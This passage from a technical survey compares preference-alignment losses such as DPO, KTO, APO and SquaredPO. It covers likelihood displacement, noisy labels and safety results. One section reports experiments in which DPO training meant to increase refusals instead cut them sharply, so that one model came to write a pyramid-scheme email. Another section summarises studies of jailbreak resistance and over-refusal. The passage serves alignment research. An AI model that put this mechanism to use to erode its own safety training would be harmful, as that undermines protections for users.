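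They propose using APO-zero when the preferred answers are better than the model's own and APO-down when they are worse. They tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Source of the preferred answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
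|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +1.1 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| The model itself, chosen by GPT-4 Turbo | +4.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| The model's answers, lightly revised by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.6 | +7.7 | −1.1 |
| New answers from GPT-4 Turbo | −5.0 | −1.7 | −6.5 |

The first three rows fit the prediction. In the last row, the preferred answers were again better than the model's own, but APO-zero made the model worse. Plain SFT on those answers worked best, improving the model by 2.5 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute APO-zero's failure to irrelevant differences between the two answers in each pair, which light revision avoids. So knowing whether the preferred answers are better than the model's own is not enough to choose a loss.

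The size of the benefit is also uncertain. On the revised answers, APO-zero beat DPO by 7.1 points on this version of the test, but by only 0.9 points two months later on a version with different questions. The evidence that APO-zero does better than DPO is stronger, since it also led when scores were averaged over all the checkpoints.

### The cost of moving all the scores together

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, argue that controlling absolute score levels may be wasteful. The average score of all the answers to a prompt can differ from one prompt to another. A pairwise loss does not depend on that average, but a pointwise loss generally does, so it may use part of a model's limited capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together.

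Take two prompts, each with one pair, and the simplest pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected scores | 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| DPO's push on each score | +0.12 and −0.12 | +0.12 and −0.12 |
| Pointwise push on each score | +0.05 and −0.73 | +0.73 and −0.05 |
| Sum of the pointwise pushes | −0.68 | +0.68 |

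DPO treats the prompts identically. The pointwise loss mostly lowers the scores for prompt 1 and raises those for prompt 2. If both pairs moved to scores of 1 and $-1$, the pointwise loss would fall from 1.36 to 0.63 per prompt, even though the ranking and the margin would stay the same. KTO has the same tendency because its reference point is shared across a batch and can't adjust to each prompt's average.

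Gorbatovski and colleagues predict that this matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because a model has more than enough capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones. Their controlled comparison of eight losses broadly fits this pattern. To isolate the mechanism, they also trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to rank artificial answers, adding 0.9 to the quality of both answers for half the prompts. They report that these tests support the explanation.

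However, the tiny networks leave out what makes the level valuable. Their scores are unconstrained numbers, while a language model's score for an answer determines how likely the model is to write it. Raising both scores in a language model takes probability from answers that nobody judged, which may be exactly what a developer wants if both answers are good. The tests also tracked how strongly the scores depended on the prompt, but they measured success only by how often the better answer ranked higher, which moving both scores by the same amount cannot improve. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the differences between prompts is useful.

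### When unpaired data decides the matter

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that good-or-bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons, so a method that learns less from each label could still do better by training on more of them. This argument supports KTO but not Cal-DPO or APO, which need pairs, and it supports NCA only where ratings are available.

Judging answers one at a time is the clear choice when feedback arrives that way, as it does from a thumbs-up button, or when bad examples far outnumber good ones. DPO would have to discard most of this data or make up answers to pair with it. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses KTO with single-answer labels to make reasoning models more factual, and cites KTO's robustness to unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

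Unpaired labels can reflect how users feel about the subject of a prompt as well as the quality of the answer. Users may give a thumbs-down to every answer about a tax bill because they dislike the bill, and a pointwise loss will penalize those answers. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels this effect. The KTO experiments don't show how serious the problem is, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting up existing preference data instead of collecting ratings from users.

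The argument about cost doesn't apply to a developer who already has pairs. In that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO if the preferences are fairly clean and consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

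## When training makes the preferred answer less likely

In the worked pair, with log-ratios of $-2$ and $-12$, DPO's loss has fallen even though the policy has become about seven times less likely to write the preferred answer. Training accuracy wouldn't show this either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that accuracy counts how often the ratio between the two answers has moved in the preferred direction, which can happen while both lose probability. The harm from this likelihood displacement depends on which answers gain the lost probability.

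### How one step can lower both answers

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A pairwise loss on the log-ratios widens the margin by moving the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so a small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta_w \propto \|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta_l \propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The first change minus the second is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin widens. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Similar answers depend on many of the same features inside the model, so their gradients overlap a lot. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. An answer outside the pair becomes more likely if its own gradient points roughly the same way as $g_w-g_l$.

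An invented model with three possible words shows where the probability can go. The model computes two numbers from the prompt and stores two numbers for each word: $(-2, 0.5)$ for "No", $(-3, 0)$ for "Never" and $(2, 0.5)$ for "Yes". Each word's logit is the dot product of its numbers with the prompt's, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. Training changes only the prompt's numbers. To favour "No" over "Never", it moves them along $(1, 0.5)$, the numbers for "No" minus those for "Never".

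| Prompt's numbers | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-probability gap, "No" minus "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 8), at the start | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 3 |
| (0, 8.5) | 49.6% | 0.7% | 49.6% | 4.25 |
| (1, 9) | 1.8% | under 0.01% | 98.2% | 5.5 |

The loss falls at every step, but the model ends up saying "Yes". The preferred word, "No", differs from the rejected word mainly in being less negative, so training pushes the model toward less negative answers, and this raises the probability of "Yes" the most.

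In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues produced the same reversal in real models by training each one on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token long. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes", so the meaning of the answer was preserved. The researchers call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign. IPO also caused the reversal in OLMo-1B, though in the other two models tested it lowered the preferred answer's probability less than DPO did. Earlier explanations attributed the reversal to limited model capacity or interference between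 many training examples, but neither can be necessary, because it occurred with one prompt and single-token answers.

### A measure of similarity between paired answers

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

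$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2.$$

This is the same condition for the preferred answer becoming less likely, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats the embeddings as free parameters and considers only infinitesimal steps. It also replaces a set of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, with 1.

The score worked well despite these strong simplifications. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two answers and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, failed to predict displacement.

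CHES partly depends on the length of the answers, though. The inner product of two hidden embeddings is almost always positive, so a longer rejected answer raises the score, and many of the highest-scoring preference pairs had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

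In the main experiment of *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt they took from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. They labeled refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a small reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. After one pass of DPO with a beta of 0.1, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

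Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. The models were in effect learning to prefer "No" to "Never". In one pair, Llama had refused twice, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. Razin and colleagues also trained only on pairs in which both answers complied, and this did similar damage.

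Razin and colleagues trained aggressively, using the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, $5\times10^{-6}$. This is ten times the rate that Pipano and colleagues describe as a standard choice for DPO, and a gentler run would probably do less damage. But a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result, because the data contained only unsafe prompts and rewarded only refusals.

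### Unequal gradients

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace DPO's weaknesses to a different cause. They take the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's probability, $\pi_w$ or $\pi_l$, instead of its log-probability, and find

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_w}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_l}=-\frac{\pi_l}{\pi_w}.$$

If the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as steep in the rejected answer's probability as in the preferred answer's. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO concentrates on rejected answers, which makes it sensitive to noisy data and to answers unlike the model's own.

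As in Liu and colleagues' account of length bias, the imbalance disappears when the slopes are taken with respect to log-probabilities, and training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. Ma and colleagues' analysis also can't explain displacement, which requires the gradients of different answers' logits to overlap, because it assumes that they don't. Under that assumption, a step on one pair raises the preferred answer's logit by $\delta$ and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes by $\delta\,(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)$, which is never negative.

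Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, may be useful even so. It multiplies the preferred answer's log-ratio by a weight and the rejected answer's by one minus that weight. With $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the two answers' log-probabilities under the policy, the weight is

$$\lambda_w=\frac{\ell_l}{\ell_w+\ell_l}.$$

For the two invented answers A and B, with log-probabilities of $-60$ and $-120$, the preferred answer gets a weight of 0.67 if people chose A and 0.33 if they chose B. The method therefore tends to favour the shorter answer.

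Ma and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Reward models trained on the same data rated 68.2% of answers safe after DPO and 86.2% after Balanced-DPO, and also rated the Balanced-DPO answers more helpful. On the helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the share rated safe rose only from 78.3% to 81.9%. Setting both weights to one half is equivalent to halving beta in DPO, so some of the gain could come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

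### What each remedy holds in place

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises a fall in the preferred answer directly:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\lambda\max(0,-h_\theta(y_w))\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the worked pair, with $\lambda=5$, it cancels the whole margin of 1. The upward push on the preferred answer's log-probability rises from 0.027 to 0.3, while the downward push on the rejected answer's rises only from 0.027 to 0.05. But because the penalty is inside the logistic function, a large enough fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can still offset it.

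An SFT term directly raises the preferred answer's probability, whatever probability the reference model gave it. Pang, Yuan and colleagues added one to DPO in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, also in 2024. The term adds an upward push that stays constant as the margin grows. With a coefficient of 0.1 and no correction for length, it increases the push on the worked pair's preferred answer from 0.027 to 0.127. Huang and colleagues' counterexample shows that such a term doesn't always prevent over-optimisation, but it doesn't show whether the term prevents displacement in practice.

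*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the downward push on a rejected answer that has already become very unlikely, since pushing it further mostly disturbs the probabilities of other answers.

Filtering removes the pairs that make the preferred answer less likely and leaves the loss unchanged. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a compliant answer. They compared this with adding an SFT term, and with running DPO on more distinct pairs made from human-labelled answers from other models. The figures are the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability over three runs.

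| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on other models' answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The SFT term protected the refusals, as intended, but filtering produced more of them, even though the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability. When a pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the lost probability evidently goes to other refusals.

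With filtering, a developer would have to discard most of the data, because keeping more than 15% of the pairs in this experiment brought the damage back. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs at all. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and controls the order of training instead. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it achieved higher win rates than either DPO-Positive or DPO with an SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

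### Divergences chosen to resist displacement

Pipano and colleagues try to resist displacement through the choice of divergence. The derivation of f-DPO already requires $f'(u)$ to tend to minus infinity as the probability ratio $u$ approaches zero. They also require $f$ to reach its minimum at a ratio of at least 1.

They arrive at it by proving that the f-DPO loss is also the solution to a second problem, in which the penalty covers only answers in the dataset. Probability can then move to unseen answers free of charge. If $\hat r$ is the highest reward among the unseen answers, and no answer in the dataset exceeds it, the best policy for this problem can satisfy

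$$\beta f'(u)=r(x,y)-\hat r$$

for every answer in the dataset. The right-hand side is never positive, so $u$ can't be larger than the ratio at which $f$ has its minimum. For KL, $f(u)=u\log u$ and the minimum is at $1/e$, or about 0.37. Both answers in a pair therefore lose at least 63% of their probability. The worked pair fits this account exactly if its two rewards fall short of $\hat r$ by 0.1 and 1.1. The function behind χPO has its minimum at 0.57, which suggests milder displacement.

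Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(u)=\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which isn't convex and has its minimum at 1. The score is

$$s(u)=\beta\,\frac{\log u}{u},$$

or DPO's score with beta divided by the probability ratio. If the preferred answer becomes 7.4 times less likely, its beta becomes 7.4 times larger.

However, the second condition can't be the real explanation, because whether DPO meets it depends on how the same divergence is written. Adding $c\,(u-1)$ to $f$ moves its minimum but doesn't change the divergence, because the ratios average 1 under the reference model. It doesn't change the loss either, because the constant $c$ cancels between the two scores. For example, $u\log u-u+1$ gives the same KL divergence and DPO loss as $u\log u$, but its minimum is at 1. Pipano and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary, but even this holds only for a particular way of writing $f$.

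SquaredPO's resistance more likely comes from the shape of its score. At a beta of 0.01, if the preferred answer's probability stays the same, the margin reaches 5 once the rejected answer has become about 107 times less likely. To reach the same margin, DPO would need a gap of 500 between the log-ratios. SquaredPO therefore stops learning from most pairs early, much as forward KL does.

The results are consistent with this. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries at that beta, updating a small set of added weights, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model:

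| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its summaries were hardly better than those the model wrote before training. After one pass, the three methods also had similar length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, from 29.2% to 29.6%. The settings were chosen for DPO, so tuning them might help SquaredPO.

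SquaredPO's effect on displacement was much clearer. Among preferred answers that lost probability in DPO's first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2%. For a small Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% with DPO and 1.6% with SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less likely with SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller.

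### When a fall is harmless

Some fall is unavoidable. If the reference model wrote the answers, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model at all. Preferred answers can then gain on average only if rejected answers lose more. (Memorised answers can escape this limit.)

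It can also be right for the preferred answer to become less likely. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a log-ratio of $r/\beta-\log Z$, so it lowers the probability of every answer whose reward is below $\beta\log Z$. In the three-answer example, where $\beta$ is 1 and $\log Z$ is 0.77, an answer with a reward of 0.5 should become less likely even if it was preferred to an answer with a reward of 0. For this reason, APO-down is designed to make both answers less likely.

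Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there. In their filtered run, the model refused more often even though the preferred refusals became less likely, which supports this view. The size of the drop in the preferred answers' probability is therefore a poor sign of harm by itself. A developer learns more by sampling answers from the policy and checking what has replaced the preferred ones, especially on prompts where a small change in meaning turns a good answer into a harmful one.

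### Safety comparisons of the variants

DPO usually makes models safer when each pair contains a safe answer and an unsafe one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts. For the unsafe prompts, the preferred answer was always safe and the rejected one unsafe. They compared DPO with CPO, SimPO and SafeDPO. SafeDPO uses safety labels to correct or drop pairs and requires a larger margin between safe and unsafe answers. Their own method, B-DPO, gives less weight to whichever answer in a pair is more strongly tied to the prompt in the model's predictions.

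The table averages four tests of how often a model responds safely. Two use plain harmful requests, and two use jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals.

| Method | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.6% | 57.8% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 83.8% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| CPO | 78.5% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| SimPO | 74.1% | 55.5% | 68.5% |
| SafeDPO | 81.5% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
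| B-DPO | 88.8% | 79.5% | 80.5% |

DPO beat three of the four variants on every model. CPO, despite its SFT term, left all three models less safe than before training, so preventing displacement isn't enough for safety. But every method used the same learning rate on a given model, from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ depending on the model. SimPO had already damaged Llama 3's performance in mathematics at the lower rate of $10^{-6}$, so its scores here may reflect the learning rate more than the loss. Zhao and colleagues also tuned B-DPO on one of the four tests. One of the jailbreak tests has only 50 prompts, and none of the four tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

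Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured such over-refusal. They fine-tuned eight base models to follow instructions, trained them on safety preferences with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO or their own loss, Suan, and averaged the results. DPO and SafeDPO gave the strongest protection against harmful requests, but also refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. IPO preserved answer quality and seldom over-refused, but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals or the drop in answer quality. It combines a logistic loss on the policy's own log-probabilities with a term that mildly pulls both answers' log-ratios towards zero.

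Cherednichenko and Klypa measured likelihoods on Gemma 2 and found that preferred answers lost much of their probability under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely prevented this. Displacement thus coincided with lower quality and more over-refusal, but also with strong protection against harmful requests. The comparison favours Suan, because they tuned it and ran the other methods at their published default settings. They also found that Llama 3.1 stopped writing sensible text when trained with DPO at a beta of 0.01, so its rate of harmful answers was not a meaningful measure of safety.

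DPO doesn't always increase over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a Hausa-language model refused every harmful prompt after SFT and DPO, and DPO cut its refusals of harmless prompts to 11%. But 94% to 95% of refusals after DPO were of low quality. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of the responses to harmful prompts, depending on the training data, were of medium or high quality. The study attributes the poor writing to DPO's purely relative objective, which rewards the model for making a refusal more likely relative to a compliant answer, whether or not the refusal is fluent.

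Ordinary preference data can also weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining had ended on web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining had ended on safety-related text. Displacement was not necessarily the cause, because votes that favor answers over refusals would have the same effect.

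## The view that pairs deserve different weights, and the evidence on wrong labels

DPO counts every pair equally and assumes every label is correct. This is risky because its gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is largest on pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, and these pairs tend to be mislabeled more often. Many researchers have therefore changed the loss to give doubtful pairs less weight, or even negative weight.

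### Why a label may be doubtful

Some labels are mistakes, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Others reflect real disagreement, because people want different things from an answer. Sometimes the two answers are almost equally good, and the label reflects a preference too slight to matter.

A developer who has only the labels can't distinguish these cases. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of people prefer one answer, and that each label then flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The answer wins a share $q=(1-\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon(1-\eta)$ of the recorded comparisons. If 90% of people prefer it and 20% of labels flip, it wins 74%. An answer that 74% of people prefer would win the same share with no flipped labels. The developer would want to undo the flips in the first case but keep the 74% in the second.

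Disagreement about preference labels is common. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) sorted the 10,461 pairs of MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, by how the annotators voted. The annotators were unanimous on 42% of the pairs and split on 46%, and on the remaining 12% their most frequent verdict was a tie. On UltraFeedback, an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels, though the reward model may be wrong in some of those cases.

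### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for DPO's loss on a pair. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, assumes that the label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

The second form follows because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. Smoothing the label therefore adds a constant pull of size $\varepsilon$ towards a smaller margin. The total push on the margin is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. If 20% of the labels are flipped, this margin is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

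Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan took a different approach in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals DPO's loss on the correct labels. Try $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$. A flip swaps the two terms, so the average is $\ell(m)$ if

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad \varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b=0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives robust DPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

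The extra term now has the opposite sign from the one in conservative DPO. For the worked pair, with a margin of 1 and 20% flips, $\ell(1)$ is 0.313 and $\ell(-1)$ is 1.313, so the loss is 0.51 under conservative DPO and $-0.02$ under robust DPO. The push on the margin is 0.27 under DPO, 0.07 under conservative DPO and 0.60 under robust DPO. Conservative DPO's push is small because the margin is already close to the value at which the push reaches zero. Robust DPO keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets, with a push that can't fall below one third at this flip rate.

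The better behaviour depends on whether the model memorises individual labels or learns what many similar pairs have in common. The table shows the margin that minimises each loss, first for a pair with one label and then for a pair with many labels, 74% of which favour the same answer. If 90% of the labels favoured that answer before 20% of all labels were flipped at random, the correct margin is 2.20.

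| Loss, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ | One label | Many labels, 74% in favour |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 2.20 |

DPO's figure in the last column is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the optimum that Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Random flips have already made DPO's margin too small, and conservative DPO shrinks it further. However, conservative DPO also limits how far the model can go in memorising one wrong label. Robust DPO restores the correct margin on average, but only if $\varepsilon$ is right, and it pushes the model hard to fit every label, including the wrong ones.

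Random label flips at a rate below 50% also don't change which answer should rank higher, but they shrink the gap between the log-ratios. In the example they halve it, as doubling beta would. A developer could offset much of this by choosing a smaller beta, so comparing these losses at one shared beta partly measures how strongly each restrains the policy.

The names cause confusion too. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, call the smoothed loss robust DPO. Cho and colleagues list a baseline called rDPO but cite Park and colleagues' length penalty for it, so it is unclear which loss they ran.

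### Losses that discount pairs the policy ranks wrongly

Robust DPO needs to know the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid this with losses for which $f(m)+f(-m)$ is a constant $K$. Averaged over random flips, such a loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon f(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon K.$$

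Flipped labels scale down the loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-m)$, has this property. Its gradient with respect to $m$ has magnitude $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks toward zero on badly ranked pairs, just as KTO's gradient does on badly ranked answers.

Robust preference optimization (ROPO), from Liang, Chen and colleagues in 2024, adds a sigmoid term to DPO's logistic loss so that badly ranked pairs still have some influence on training. The full method also filters out suspicious pairs and samples new answers.

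Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues in the same year, borrows from distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for data that differ from the training set. It replaces the average loss with

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}\big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a new setting. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, on top of DPO's own gradient weight. Distributional robustness normally means guarding against the worst case, which would give more weight to pairs with a high loss. Dr. DPO gives them less. At $\beta'=1$ the formula reduces to $-\log\mathbb E[\sigma(m)]$, which is lowest exactly where the average sigmoid loss is lowest. Two methods with quite different justifications therefore come to nearly the same thing.

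The table shows the push on the margin. Methods that need a flip rate use an assumed rate of 20%, and the two terms of ROPO's loss each have a weight of one half.

| Loss | $m=-3$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Logistic and sigmoid, half each | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
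| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The property that makes the sigmoid loss robust to wrong labels is a drawback when people really disagree, because the loss, like KTO, keeps moving the policy towards the majority's choice. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover only the ranking of answers, not the size of the difference in reward.

### Adaptive beta, varying targets and WPO

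Other methods vary something else from pair to pair or from batch to batch. Adaptive beta (β-DPO, 2024) sets beta for each small batch of pairs:

$$\beta=\beta_0\,\big(1+\alpha\,(\bar m-m_0)\big).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the batch's average margin, $m_0$ is a running average over earlier batches and $\alpha$ sets how strongly beta responds to the difference between them. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a batch whose average margin is 1 above the running average gets a beta of 0.15. Beta therefore restrains the policy more on batches with unusually wide margins. The method also tends to drop pairs whose margins are far from the average in either direction.

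DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, accounts for the strength of each preference by giving the pair a target margin $\gamma$ that grows with the gap between the two answers' ratings. The push on a pair with margin $m$ is $\sigma(\gamma-m)$, so at a margin of 1 it is 0.27 for a target of 0 and 0.73 for a target of 2. ODPO needs these ratings as well as labels, and they come from outside the model.

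Sun and colleagues' γ-PO uses no such outside information. It sets a larger target for pairs on which the policy's margin is already large, and keeps all the targets close to a common starting value. Suppose two pairs have margins of 0 and 2. A fixed target of 1 gives them pushes of 0.73 and 0.27. Targets of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.62 and 0.38, which moves some of the training from the unclear pair to the clear one. This helps if a small margin indicates a doubtful label, but does harm if the pair is merely difficult or if the policy is confident and wrong.

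Weighted preference optimization (WPO, 2024) weights pairs by how likely the policy is to write the two answers. The basic weight is the product of the answers' typical token probabilities. For the invented answers A and B, with 0.30 and 0.45, it is about 0.14. WPO then adjusts for how predictable the text is at each position. It aims to make a fixed dataset resemble the policy's own output, much as IS-DPO does with probability ratios. The weight doesn't depend on how credible the label is, so a mislabelled pair keeps its full weight if the policy would readily write both answers.

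### DPO-PRO and soft labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that developers have an estimate $q$ of how strongly people prefer an answer, for example from several annotators or from a reward model. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable preference within a certain distance of $q$. The distance is a chi-squared divergence of at most $\rho$, and the worst case has a simple form:

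$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}.$$

The sign is whichever makes the loss larger, and $\hat p$ is kept between 0 and 1. In effect, DPO-PRO adds a penalty of $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$ to the loss, which is largest when $q$ is near one half. With $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, the penalty lowers the best margin from 1.39 to 0.72. With the same $\rho$, any preference weaker than about 65%, such as $q=0.6$, has a best margin of zero and so counts as a tie. If each pair has a single hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is plain DPO.

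The researchers trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They took $q$ from a reward model and mixed in flipped labels. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the data.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
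| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO trailed both baselines when no labels were flipped and when 30% were, and led only when 60% were. When a reward model was the judge instead, DPO-PRO led with no labels flipped and with 60% flipped. The paper states that it led on this measure at every noise level, but with 30% of labels flipped, the paper's figures are 27.8% for the best version of DPO-PRO, 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO.

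DPO-PRO probably led at 60% wrong labels because it moved less from its starting point. When more than half the labels are wrong, the data favour the worse answer, and without that information a method can do no better than learn nothing. At 60%, every mixed preference lies between 40% and 60%, so with $\rho=0.1$ the loss treats every pair as a tie.

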